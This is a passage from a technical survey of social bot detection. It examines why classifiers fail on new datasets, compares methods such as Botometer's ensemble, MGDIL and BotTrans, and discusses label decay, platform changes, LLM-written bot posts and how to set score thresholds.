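To check whether the features are the problem, researchers can train a new classifier on the new dataset with the same features and test it within that dataset. Yang and colleagues did this with their 20 features and got an AUC of 0.84 on gilani-2017 and 0.87 on cresci-rtbust-2019, while classifiers trained on other datasets in the table average only 0.63 and 0.60. The features therefore contain enough information for much better scores, so the loss must come mainly from what the classifiers learned elsewhere. If the new classifier also does badly, the features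 may be too coarse. Torusdağ and colleagues found that the features of one detector, by Efthimion and colleagues, took only 120 different combinations of values across the 14,368 accounts of cresci-2017, and no classifier can separate a bot from a human if their features are identical.

A researcher can check whether the accounts have changed by training a classifier to guess which dataset an account comes from, separately for bots and humans. If it can't do better than chance, accounts from the different datasets look alike in the features it uses. Hays and colleagues tried this with shallow decision trees. The trees reached a balanced accuracy of 43% on humans from six datasets, where guessing gives 17%, and 75% on spam bots from seven datasets, where guessing gives 14%. The researcher can then find out which class causes the failure by testing the original bot detector on the new bots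 mixed with the old humans, and on the old bots mixed with the new humans.

Label conflict is the hardest to establish, because it can produce the same scores as a change in the accounts. One group of annotators can check for it directly by relabeling a sample from both datasets with the same guide. If their labels match one dataset and not the other, the datasets use different definitions or one has many mistakes. A check that takes less work is to find pairs of accounts, one from each dataset, with nearly identical features and opposite labels, and read their posts. Two automated news feeds with different labels would be a conflict, while a spammer and a football fan with the same follower count and posting rate would suggest that the classifier lacks a feature to tell them apart.

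Yang and colleagues give contradictory labels and too few features as possible reasons for AUCs below 0.5. Neither they nor Hays and colleagues relabelled accounts to measure how much each contributes.

### How much the small feature sets explain

Four features, or even 20, give little information about an account, so the poor transfer might come from the tests and not from the datasets. The four features that Hays and colleagues used are weak. Even on accounts from the training datasets, the forests had a balanced accuracy of only 71% to 83%, while a single question about the right feature reaches 97% on cresci-2017. But in six of the ten tests, even that performance almost disappeared on the dataset left out. Hays and colleagues also repeated the train-on-one tests with every feature that each pair of datasets had in common, and report that the results were qualitatively the same.

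Yang and colleagues trained a forest with 20 profile features on the same eight datasets as Botometer, which uses more than 1,000, so the two can be compared more directly. On data that neither had trained on, the extra features raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.96 on midterm-18 and from 0.57 to 0.71 on cresci-rtbust-2019. They barely helped on gilani-2017 (0.64 to 0.67) or botwiki-verified (0.91 to 0.92). On gilani-2017 and cresci-rtbust-2019, Botometer still scored far below the 0.97 it reached in cross-validation on its training data. Yang and colleagues also improved some of the 20-feature forest's scores by leaving out part of the training data.

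Torusdağ and colleagues reprint similar results from Botometer's makers. Botometer found 70% of the bots in botometer-feedback-2019 after training on other accounts from that dataset, but only 34% after training on cresci-2017.

The experiment with the missing bot classes is the clearest evidence that features are often not the problem. With the 30 features of Echeverría and colleagues unchanged, eight examples raised the share of job spammers that the model caught from 4% to 85%, so the features were already sufficient to distinguish these bots from humans. But 256 examples raised the share of honeypot bots caught by only about 4 points. More or better features might help with those bots, or some of the labels may be wrong.

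## Training a classifier to work on new accounts

Researchers have tried three ways to make classifiers transfer better: choosing the training datasets more carefully, training a separate classifier for each type of bot, and learning features that do not depend on the dataset. All three have raised scores on some unseen datasets, but the gains look smaller after allowing for overlapping accounts, easy test sets and artefacts in the tests.

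### Choosing which datasets to train on

When Yang and colleagues compared datasets, no classifier trained on a single dataset worked on all the others, so they searched for the best combination. They started with the eight datasets used to train Botometer's third version. Eight datasets can form 256 combinations, but only 247 include both bots and humans, because three of the datasets contain only bots and one contains only humans.

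Yang and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees on each combination, using 20 profile features, and put every forest through six tests:

- its AUC on each of four datasets outside the eight: botwiki-verified, midterm-18, gilani-2017 and cresci-rtbust-2019
- its AUC in five-fold cross-validation on its own training data
- the rank correlation between its scores and Botometer's on 100,000 unlabelled accounts from Twitter's live feed

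They ranked the 247 forests in each of the six tests, multiplied each forest's ranks together and chose the forest with the smallest product. This method favors a few very good ranks over steady results. With two tests, for example, a forest that ranks 1st and 100th (product 100) beats one that ranks 11th in both (product 121).

M196 ranked first. The table compares it with M246, the forest trained on all eight datasets, and with Botometer, which uses its full set of features.

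| Test | M196 | M246, trained on everything | Botometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on botwiki-verified | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| AUC on midterm-18 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| AUC on gilani-2017 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| AUC on cresci-rtbust-2019 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| AUC in cross-validation | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with Botometer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

M196 was trained on 18,540 accounts and M246 on 67,825, so leaving out nearly three-quarters of the data improved the AUC on all four unseen datasets. The gains were large only on the two easy ones. On gilani-2017 and cresci-rtbust-2019, M196 still scored far below the 0.84 and 0.87 that a forest reaches with the same features when trained on those datasets. Even at the best threshold for the unseen datasets, M196 found only 68% of their bots, compared with 93% in cross-validation.

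More data won't necessarily help here, because some labels are wrong and the accounts don't all come from the same distribution. Suppose that among accounts with very few posts, a large dataset has 900 bots and 100 humans, and a small one has 10 bots and 90 humans. After pooling, 910 of these 1,100 accounts are bots, so a random forest that can't separate the two sources will label them all as bots. It will be wrong about 90 of the 100 accounts in the small dataset, and about most new accounts that resemble them.

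Two of the eight datasets, caverlee-2011 and a collection of 17,882 spam bots that share scam sites, supply 79% of all the bots. The three best forests were trained without either one. All three used the same four datasets, to which one added 62 political bots, another added 1,087 purchased followers, and the third added nothing. Dropping the two large collections also raised the share of celebrities among the human examples from 23% to 56%, which may have helped on botwiki-verified, where the humans are verified accounts.

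The four "unseen" datasets were left out of training, but their scores were used in choosing M196, so those scores don't measure how it would do on a fifth dataset. On midterm-18, which has more than 50,000 accounts, the jump from 0.83 to 0.99 is far too large to be luck. On cresci-rtbust-2019, which has only 693 accounts, an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gain of 0.03 is weak evidence. A fairer test would be to choose the forest using three of the datasets, score it on the fourth, and repeat this for each of the four.

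The other two tests are also imperfect. Cross-validation favours combinations of datasets in which bots are easy to separate from humans, and the correlation with Botometer is higher for a forest that makes the same mistakes as Botometer.

### A separate classifier for each type of bot

Leaving out data also removes whatever kinds of bot it contained. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, trained a separate classifier for each type of bot instead. When they trained random forests on one dataset and tested them on another, most humans in the new dataset still got low bot scores, but so did many of the bots. Bots seemed to differ between datasets more than humans did.

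The most useful features also differed by type of bot. In cresci-2017, the best feature for detecting ordinary spam bots was how much their use of adjectives varied. For spam bots posing as people, it was a measure of their tweets' sentiment, and for fake followers, it was the ratio of accounts followed to followers.

Their system, which became Botometer's fourth version, works in three steps.

1. One forest, RF₀, learns from all the bots and humans together. This is the old Botometer.
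2. For each type of bot, another forest learns from the bots of that type and an equal number of humans drawn from all the datasets. The experiments used six types: simple bots, spammers, fake followers, self-declared bots, political bots and others.
3. Each specialist's score *s* counts as its vote for "bot", while RF₀'s vote for "human" is 1 − *s*₀. The largest vote wins, and the winning forest's score becomes the account's bot score.

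Suppose RF₀ gives an account 0.30 and the fake-follower forest gives it 0.85, the highest score from any specialist. The vote for "human" is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the fake-follower forest wins and the bot score is 0.85 (before a final rescaling, which the public version omits). The old Botometer would have given 0.30. If RF₀ had given 0.10, "human" would have won with 0.90 and the bot score would have been 0.10. A small change in RF₀'s score can therefore move the bot score most of the way across the scale.

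The ensemble did about as well as the old Botometer in cross-validation, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.97. It did better on six datasets held out of training, where average recall rose from 42% to 84% and average precision from 52% to 64%.

Those averages overstate the gain. Three of the six datasets come from a study by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser that criticised Botometer, and they overlap, because one combines the humans from another with the bots from the third. Two contain bots from botwiki, which the ensemble had trained on. It still beat the old version on both when Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues left botwiki out of the training data. One dataset has only 27 bots but counts as much in the average as cresci-stock-2018, which has 7,102.

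On the merged datasets, with duplicates removed, recall rose only from 77% with the old version to 86% with the ensemble. Precision stayed at 70%, and F1 rose from 73% to 77%. Calling every account in the merged set a bot would give an F1 of 68%. The published figures imply that the ensemble flagged about 39% of the humans as bots, compared with about 35% for the old version, so balanced accuracy rose by only two or three points.

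The ensemble learns new types of bot from fewer labels than the old Botometer. In one experiment, the researchers held out the varol-icwsm dataset and then added its accounts to the training data 50 at a time. The ensemble, which needed only one new forest, improved faster than the old Botometer, which had to be retrained on everything. Fifty new accounts have little influence on a tree's splits when the tree is also trained on 67,000 old ones, but they have much more influence in a separate forest.

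The public version was later trained on several of the test datasets, including gilani-2017, cresci-rtbust-2019 and cresci-stock-2018, so the results above don't describe it exactly. In the later comparison by Feng and colleagues, it was slightly less accurate on TwiBot-20 than labeling every account a bot.

### Are the types real?

An ensemble of specialists will work on new bots if each type's training examples resemble the rest of that type. Hays and colleagues tested this using nearly the same types. Decision trees with at most four levels could separate most types from humans, with accuracies from 73% for financial bots to 94% for fake followers, and 100% for a very small set of political bots. This is consistent with Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues' claim that each type has its own recognisable features.

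But similar trees could also identify which dataset a bot of a given type came from. Their balanced accuracy was 75% on spam bots from seven datasets, as mentioned earlier, and 77% on "other bots" from three datasets, where guessing gives 33%. The differences they used had little to do with spamming. Most of the accounts that shared scam sites had liked several tweets, while other spammers had not, and one group tweeted in Italian.

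So the "spammers" in the training data are several narrow groups, not a broad sample of spammers. A specialist might still catch a new group, because two groups can differ in language and still differ from humans in the same way. Hays and colleagues did not train a spam specialist on six groups and test it on the seventh. The closest evidence is the leave-one-botnet-out experiment by Echeverría and colleagues. Their model caught 4% of one group of job spammers, even though its training data included other spam bots collected by the same team. That model was a single classifier, not an ensemble, but a specialist trained on the remaining spam groups would also have had no examples of the missing group.

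### Learning features that don't reveal the dataset

If an account's features show which dataset it came from, a classifier can learn patterns specific to that dataset. Domain-invariant learning is meant to remove this information from the features while keeping what separates bots from humans. A "domain" here is usually a dataset or a community of accounts.

MGDIL, the system that Qiao and colleagues published in 2026, is a recent example. It turns each profile into sentences, writing "unknown" for missing fields, and has a large language model summarise the account's posts under five headings, such as theme and emotional tone. A smaller language model then turns the text into a list of numbers, **h**. Training minimises the sum

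*L* = *L*(label) + 0.2 × *L*(dataset) + 0.2 × *L*(contrast).

The first term is the ordinary error in classifying accounts as bots or humans.

The second term is the error of a small network that learns to predict from **h** which of the 13 training datasets an account came from. Training passes corrections backwards through this network and then into the language model, flipping their sign in between. This is called gradient reversal. As a result, the small network gets better at identifying the dataset, while the language model changes **h** to make the dataset harder to identify.

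The third term brings together accounts that have the same label but come from different datasets. For an account *i* and such a partner *p*, it is

−log [ exp(*s*ᵢₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(*s*ᵢₐ/τ) ],

where *s* is the similarity between two accounts, τ is a constant, and the sum covers all of *i*'s partners and all accounts with the opposite label. With one partner at similarity 0.8, one opposite account at 0.2 and τ = 0.5, the loss is 0.26. If the opposite account moves up to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. *BotSSCL* (2024) had already applied contrastive learning to bot detection, with the aim of making a detector transfer between datasets.

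Hiding which dataset an account came from makes some errors unavoidable when datasets have different shares of bots. Suppose one dataset is 80% bots and another 20%, and **h** makes their accounts indistinguishable as groups. Any classifier will then flag the same share *f* of both. Its error rate is at least |*f* − 0.8| on the first and |*f* − 0.2| on the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 60 percentage points for any *f*. MGDIL's training data are an extreme case, because four of the 13 datasets contain only bots and two contain only humans, so in those six the dataset alone determines the label. This may be why Qiao and colleagues got their best results with weights of 0.1 to 0.2 on the extra terms and worse results with larger weights.

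The two extra terms raised accuracy modestly, from 77.1% to 79.8% on TwiBot-20 and from 93.7% to 96.4% on Fox-2023, and made it vary much less between runs. However, Qiao and colleagues also report a comparison model with the same language model, input format and training data but neither term. Its macro-F1 on Fox-2023 averaged only 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points, compared with 89.4% for MGDIL without the terms. The two models sound identical, so the size of the benefit on Fox-2023 is uncertain.

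### Whether MGDIL's test sets were really new

MGDIL may owe part of its success on TwiBot-20 to the verified badge, and one of its experiments gives a hint of how much. Qiao and colleagues hid a random share of the profile fields and measured accuracy again. A rule that checks only the badge is about 26 points more accurate than always answering "bot", so a classifier that used only the badge would lose about 26 points multiplied by the share of badges hidden.

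| Profile fields hidden | Points MGDIL lost on TwiBot-20 | Points a badge-only classifier would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 40% | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| 60% | 16.1 | 15.6 |

A classifier with many overlapping clues should lose little accuracy when only a few fields are hidden, because the remaining fields would make up for them. MGDIL's accuracy instead fell in proportion to the amount hidden from the start, much as a badge-only classifier's would. This doesn't prove that MGDIL relies on the badge, since other fields could produce the same pattern, but hiding the badge alone would be an easy way to check.

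Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, built Fox-2023 from 1,140 bots and 1,140 humans, taking 285 humans from each of four older datasets. Three of those datasets (botometer-feedback-2019, gilani-2017 and midterm-18) are in MGDIL's training data. Unless the shared accounts were removed, MGDIL could have trained on 855 of the 1,140 humans in its Fox-2023 test.

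The published scores suggest that Qiao and colleagues removed the 855 shared humans. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models they compared, had 80.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 56.9% on Fox-2023, which is impossible when bots and humans are equally numerous. Their accuracy figures for TwiBot-20, Fox-2023 and the two combined also imply that the Fox-2023 test had roughly 1,500 accounts rather than 2,280. Removing the shared humans would leave 1,425 accounts, 80% of them bots. MGDIL's 96.4% should then be compared with the 80% accuracy of always answering "bot".

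Even without shared accounts, Fox-2023 is a narrow test. Yang and Menczer identified its bots by their links to one of three websites, so they probably all belong to one botnet, and they post mainly about cryptocurrency. The human accounts' tweets are years older. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups by topic or period without detecting automation.

### Adapting to accounts without labels

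MGDIL trains without any data from the accounts it will be tested on. Domain adaptation adds those accounts to the training data, but without their labels. This suits a researcher who has collected a new set of accounts and can't afford to label them.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BotTrans*, apply it to networks of accounts. Their model learns from several labelled networks and one unlabelled target network, and has four main parts:

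- It links each labelled account to the five most similar accounts in the other labelled networks, because bots often surround themselves with humans and their own neighbours can be misleading.
- It trains a classifier on the labelled accounts while reducing the distance between their features and those of the target accounts.
- It gives more weight to labelled networks that resemble the target in features and structure.
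- It averages the classifier's final output with a measure of how much an account differs from its neighbours, on the assumption that bots differ more.

The last part would work against a botnet whose members mostly follow one another, since each bot would look like its neighbours.

The table shows F1 averaged over many choices of target network. GCN does not adapt to the target, and AdaGCN is an earlier adaptation method.

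| Labelled networks used | GCN | AdaGCN | BotTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement comes from adaptation in general, and the parts specific to BotTrans add two to four points. BotTrans is also less sensitive to the choice of training data. Training on the two least suitable labelled networks instead of the two most suitable lowered GCN's F1 by 9 points and BotTrans's by 5.

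These tests are easier than a cross-dataset test. Shi and colleagues cut all ten networks from three datasets, TwiBot-20, TwiBot-22 and MGTAB, so at least eight of the networks must share a dataset with another. In the tests with nine labelled networks, at least eight of the ten targets therefore had a training network with the same collection method and labelling process. The networks share no accounts, but an artefact such as TwiBot-20's badge could carry over from one to another. The same applies to *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery*, which takes its communities from MGTAB alone.

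Shi and colleagues also assume that bots and humans are about equally common in every network. This avoids the problem invariant methods have when the share of bots differs between datasets, but on a live platform that share is unknown and probably far from half.

### What better training can't fix

Wrong labels in a test set can make a better classifier look worse, and a new training method can't correct them. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues found 332 accounts labelled human that the old Botometer also scored as human but the ensemble scored as bots. Three-quarters came from caverlee-2011. The team inspected 50 of the 332 and judged that the human label no longer fitted most of them, because the accounts had been inactive for years, posted spam or were run by outside applications. An inactive account is not necessarily a bot, so the ensemble may not have been right about all of them, but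 the test counted all 332 as its mistakes. The team left caverlee-2011 out of the public version.

Wrong labels do more damage when researchers also use the test sets to choose a model. If the annotators of gilani-2017 tended to call a certain kind of human a bot, a forest with the same tendency would rank higher among the 247 and would be more likely to be chosen by the product of ranks. The three datasets from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study count every politician's account as human, although media teams often run such accounts with scheduling software. A detector that recognised the software and labelled those accounts as bots would score lower.

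Adaptation that uses only unlabelled target accounts can detect that their features differ from those in the training data, but not that the target dataset defines a bot differently. An automated news feed, for example, has the same features whether or not a team labels it a bot.

The only direct way to check a classifier on new accounts is to label some of them. With 200 labelled accounts and an accuracy around 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points. A sample that size is enough to detect that accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing, but too small to confirm a gain of 2.7 points like the one from MGDIL's extra terms.

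## How labelled data goes out of date

Even with accurate labels, a classifier learns from accounts as they were when researchers collected them. After that, labelled accounts disappear, platforms change their data and bots change their behaviour. Cresci and colleagues point out that the accounts in a dataset probably date from a few years before its publication. The bots in cresci-2017 that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome date from a 2014 campaign. For *Account-history features for social bot detection* (2026), Katyal trained classifiers on accounts collected in 2017 and 2018.

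### Accounts that disappear

Researchers have often published a dataset as a list of account numbers and labels, so other teams must download the profiles and posts again. Those teams can't retrieve accounts that the platform has since suspended or the owners have deleted.

Some accounts disappear within days. Yang and Menczer sampled 4,000 accounts that had posted between 8 and 14 May 2023, and by 17 May they could no longer reach 130 of them (3%). A much larger share of labelled bots can disappear. Bots made up about 5% of the midterm-18 accounts that Botometer could still score in 2022. Even if all 8,092 human accounts had survived, only about 430 of the original 42,446 bots (1%) were left.

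*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) reports that platforms removed 60% of older bots but only 5% of newer, more human-like ones. A dataset downloaded again after a few years therefore over-represents bots that the platform failed to catch. It contains few of the obvious bots for training a classifier, and it is a harder test set than the original.

The share of bots in a dataset changes too. Twitter suspended 73.5% of the fake followers that Cresci and his team had bought. If cresci-2015 lost 73.5% of its 3,351 bots and none of its 1,950 humans, about 890 bots would remain, and the share of bots would fall from 63% to 31%. Two papers that report accuracy on cresci-2015 a few years apart may have tested on quite different accounts.

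Downloading an account's posts again can also pair an old label with new behaviour. Some of the paid retweeters that Elmas and colleagues studied were probably hijacked accounts. If an owner later returned to their account, a new download would contain a person's posts under the label "bot".

Publishing the posts along with the labels avoids both problems. The Fox-2023 dataset (Observatory on Social Media, *Fox8-23 AI-powered social bot dataset*, 2023) includes the recent tweets of all 2,280 accounts, so a team using it in 2026 has the same posts as a team that used it in 2023.

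### Changes in the platform's data

A classifier depends on the fields that a platform supplies. In 2019, Twitter stopped providing *geo_enabled*, which recorded whether a user had turned on location tagging. A classifier that relies on this field gets a blank for every account downloaded since then.

A field can also stay in the data but change its meaning. Twitter's "verified" badge stopped being a sign of prominence in late 2022, when the company began selling it. In Katyal's data, 46% of the humans and 1% of the bots had the badge. A rule that calls verified accounts human and all others bots would be right for about 69% of those accounts, compared with 57% for always answering "human". Katyal warns that a classifier for current accounts should rely on the badge much less, but had no recent labelled accounts to measure how useful it still is.

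The largest change was to research access. In early February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free use of its API, the interface through which outside programs post and download data. In *RIP Twitter bots*, Mendoza (2023) expected thousands of automated accounts to disappear as a result. Popular Science's *Twitter's latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts* gave 9 February as the planned date. An opinion piece in The Hill in May 2023 reported that the research tool Hoaxy had stopped working and that Botometer was expected to stop within days.

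Botometer now works mainly as an archive. According to *Botometer X Python API*, a notice that Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) published with the software, the version released in June 2024 no longer fetches anything from Twitter and returns scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. The university's catalogue entry, *Botometer Pro Api*, which was online in June 2026, adds that the tool can calculate new scores if the user supplies the data. An account created after June 2023 therefore has no archived score, and an older account's archived score describes how it behaved more than three years ago.

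Even the archived scores don't form one continuous series. Indiana University's *Botometer V4* explains that Botometer's fourth version replaced the third in September 2020 because bots evolve and the model needs retraining on new labels. Yang and colleagues warn that scores from different versions usually can't be compared. If a group of accounts had a higher average score in 2021 than in 2019, the new version could account for the entire increase.

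### Bots that post text from language models

Yang and Menczer found the bots in Fox-2023 through a mistake by their operator. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, often began a refusal by calling itself an AI language model, and some bots posted these refusals as tweets. The researchers searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were quoting or discussing ChatGPT. Several of the others linked to the same three suspicious websites, so the researchers labelled all 1,140 accounts that linked to those sites as bots.

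The accounts also followed one another in an unusually regular pattern, which suggests a common operator. The evidence that a language model wrote the posts is weaker, because only 1,205 tweets contain refusals. The method is also more likely to catch careless operators, and Yang and Menczer expect others to leave no such trace.

Botometer gave almost all of these bots low scores. With a threshold at the middle of its scale, its recall was close to zero for both the overall score and the scores for particular types of bot. Yang and Menczer attribute this to Botometer's training, which predates ChatGPT, and to the bots' varied behaviour, which made them hard even for experts to recognise individually.

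Older designs do much better after retraining. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, trained 11 existing detectors and their own on Fox-2023 and on BotSim-24, a dataset of bots that language models ran in a controlled environment. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of them. Judging by the scores of a detector that flagged nearly every account, half of the test accounts in each dataset were bots, so giving every account the same label would score 50%.

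| Detector | Fox-2023 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Pasricha and colleagues, order of actions | 82.0 | 53.0 |
| BotMoE, profile, text and network | 93.2 | 66.3 |
| BotRGCN, best of three versions | 97.4 | 69.2 |
| CACL, network | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| TRACE-Bot, all data | 98.5 | 97.5 |
| TRACE-Bot, profile only | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| TRACE-Bot, posts only | 82.2 | 79.5 |
| TRACE-Bot, order of actions only | 88.2 | 55.0 |

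The Fox-2023 results may mean that old designs can recognise the new bots once they have examples. The two halves of the dataset could also differ in ways unrelated to automation. TRACE-Bot's results support this second explanation, because it was designed to detect machine-written text but does equally well on Fox-2023 with only profile data and no posts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the full model is essential on BotSim-24, but the profile-only version made fewer mistakes there.

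A classifier might tell bots from humans by profile differences that come only from when researchers collected the data. Yang and Menczer gathered the bots in 2023, years after other teams had gathered the humans. TRACE-Bot's profile data include the account's creation time, its time zone and whether location tagging is off. If the released file keeps these fields as Twitter returned them, *geo_enabled* could be filled in for humans and blank for bots, which would be enough to separate the two. Training a one-question decision tree on the profile fields would show whether this happens. In BotSim-24, a profile may similarly reveal how the experimenters created the account.

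Yang and Menczer's own field test shows that a method can score well on Fox-2023 and still fail on ordinary accounts. They ran each account's tweets through OpenAI's detector of machine-written text and averaged the scores. With the best threshold, the method had an F1 of 0.84 on Fox-2023. They then applied it to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets posted in May 2023, and it flagged 815, or 41%. They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector scored even "thank you" above the threshold. The method failed because ordinary users differ from the humans in the dataset, not because the bots had changed, since the random accounts came from the same spring as the bots.

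### Relying on an account's history

If text becomes a poor clue, a detector could use the account's history instead. Katyal compared the two approaches on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. A random forest using 24 features such as account age, follower counts and the form of the username had an AUC of 0.977. A forest using 12 features of the profile description and one tweet had an AUC of 0.830, and combining the two sets gave 0.981.

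Katyal then simulated the effect of language models by moving the bots' text features towards human values. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785 in a mild version and to 0.466 in an extreme one. The history classifier was bound to stay at 0.981 because none of its features depend on the text of posts. The test data contained no text written by a language model, and the text classifier was weak because it used only surface traits such as length and the number of links. Katyal writes that there is no public, manually labelled dataset of confirmed bots that use language models, but Fox-2023, public since August 2023, would have allowed a more direct test.

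The AUC of 0.977 is probably partly an artefact of how the data was collected. The typical human in the data had about 9,800 followers and the typical bot about 175, so many of the humans were prominent people. Account age was the most important feature in the combined model. On 1 January 2018, the human accounts were on average 6.6 years old and the bot accounts 3.9. Most of the bots in Fox-2023 were more than seven years old when Yang and Menczer found them, so a rule that treats old accounts as human would misclassify most of them.

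Katyal's classifier may have missed most of the bots when it was tested on other data. It gave 16 of 100 unlabelled accounts from TwiBot-20 a bot score above 0.5, and the highest-scoring ones looked like bots. Katyal takes this as suggestive evidence that the classifier transfers. But 56% of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 are bots. If the 100 accounts had the same mix, the classifier found at most 16 of 56 bots, a recall of at most 29%.

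### Old training data against new bots

La Gatta et al. measured how well detectors trained on old Twitter data handle bots that adapt their behaviour, using a five-day experiment on a private social network with 225 human participants. The table shows F1 for two detectors, first in cross-validation on their training dataset and then on the experiment's accounts.

| Trained on | BotBuster, same dataset | BotBuster, new bots | RFS, same dataset | RFS, new bots |
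|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The published precision implies that about half of the accounts in this test were bots, so flagging every account would give an F1 of 0.68. No detector in the table beats that score. RFS matches it after training on caverlee-2011, but only because it flagged every account.

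BotBuster performs better the newer its training data, which is consistent with old data going out of date, but RFS shows no such pattern. The three datasets also differ in many ways besides age. La Gatta et al. suggest, for instance, that detectors that use the text of posts gain less from cresci-2017 because it is multilingual and the experiment was in English. The bots had also trained specifically against RFS, so its results are a poor guide to the effect of a dataset's age.

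Fresh labels improved two detectors, but the bots remained hard to detect. Retraining RFS on part of the experiment's own accounts raised its score to 0.72, only slightly better than flagging every account. Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, scored 0.48 when its prompt included labelled examples and 0.75 after further training.

### Taking Twitter's definitions to Reddit

Moving to another platform changes the accounts, the available features and the meaning of "bot". *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) studies 3,389 Reddit bots from two public lists of accounts to which users have replied "good bot" or "bad bot". It includes only accounts with at least ten of these votes. Most of the bots are long-lived and helpful, and many moderate discussions or answer commands. Sun and colleagues expect the sample to undercount covert bots, whose owners may delete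 them before they collect ten votes.

The Reddit labels fit a broad definition of a bot as an automated account, but not the definition behind TwiBot-20, which is intended for finding bots with malicious goals. A classifier that applied TwiBot-20's definition perfectly would label most of the Reddit bots "not a bot", and a test against the Reddit labels would count those answers as errors.

The useful features differ as well. Sun and colleagues grouped the bots into 18 types using 23 features, including the number of communities where a bot posts, how closely its comments resemble the posts they answer, and whether users summon it with a command. SGBot and Katyal's classifier mainly use follower counts and profile traits, none of which are among the 23. The types overlap a good deal, with an average silhouette score of 0.245 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean better-separated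 groups.

Sun and colleagues provide a rare long-term record of a bot population on Reddit. The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, before Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for its API. The mix of bot types hardly changed, so a list of helpful Reddit bots may go out of date more slowly than a list of Twitter spammers, though the activity of some types rose and fell sharply. The study did not test a Twitter classifier on Reddit, and its data cannot be used to measure false positives because they contain no human accounts.

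### Measuring the loss per year

The closest thing to a test ordered in time is the one by Qiao and colleagues, who tested on datasets newer than their training data. But each test dataset also came from a different team, with its own sources and labelling, so the drop in scores can't be put down to age. Isolating the effect of time takes accounts that one team gathers and labels in the same way over several years. With such data, the procedure is:

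1. Date every account. Record when the owner created it, when researchers downloaded its posts and when annotators labelled it. Check that the bots and humans in each period have similar download dates.
2. Remove any field that the platform dropped or redefined during those years, such as *geo_enabled* or "verified", or test the classifier with and without it.
3. Choose a cutoff date. Train one classifier on accounts from before it, and test it on accounts from after it.
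4. Train a second classifier on part of the newer accounts, and test it on the same newer accounts as the first.
5. Divide the difference between the two scores by the number of years between the old and new training data.
6. Repeat with other cutoff dates, because a change in the platform may cause a sudden drop and not a steady decline.

Suppose a classifier trained on accounts from 2019 has an AUC of 0.80 on accounts from 2023, and one trained on accounts from 2023 has an AUC of 0.92 on the same test. The older training data lowers the AUC by 0.12 over four years, an average of 0.03 a year. Comparing the 0.80 with the older classifier's score on 2019 accounts would be misleading, because the 2023 bots may be harder to detect even for a classifier trained on them. Using AUC keeps a change in the share of bots from being mistaken for a drop in performance.

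The last step is to label a fresh sample using the original guide and relabel some of the old accounts. If annotators now disagree with the old labels, part of the apparent loss in performance comes from accounts that changed hands or stopped posting. The fresh labels can also be used for retraining, but they need to be accurate. La Gatta et al. retrained detectors day by day on correct labels, which usually helped. When they used participants' reports of suspected bots instead, the gains were often similar, but some detectors got worse.

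## Setting a threshold and counting the bots

Even a classifier trained on fresh, accurate labels gives each account only a score. To estimate how many bots follow a politician or joined a debate, researchers choose a threshold and count the accounts that score above it. The accuracy of that count depends on the classifier's error rates and on the share of bots among the accounts, and that share is usually what the researchers want to find out.

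### Why rare bots mean low precision

Two rates describe a classifier at a given threshold: recall, *R*, and the false-positive rate, *f*, which is the share of humans that it flags. Neither changes with the number of bots, as long as the bots and humans are of the same kinds. Precision does change. If *b* is the prevalence, the flagged accounts are made up of *Rb* bots and *f*(1 − *b*) humans, measured as shares of all accounts, so precision is

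*P* = *Rb* / (*Rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, calculated that Botometer's third version, with a threshold of 0.76, would have a recall of 0.20 and a precision of 0.59 on a population with 15% bots. Solving the formula for *f* gives

*f* = *Rb*(1 − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *b*)) = (0.20 × 0.15 × 0.41) / (0.59 × 0.85),

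or about 2.45%. At this threshold, Botometer flags about one human in 41. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to 10,000 accounts with different shares of bots.

| Share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision | Share of all accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 123 | 0.89 | 11.2% |
| 15% | 300 | 208 | 0.59 | 5.1% |
| 5% | 100 | 233 | 0.30 | 3.3% |
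| 1% | 20 | 243 | 0.08 | 2.6% |

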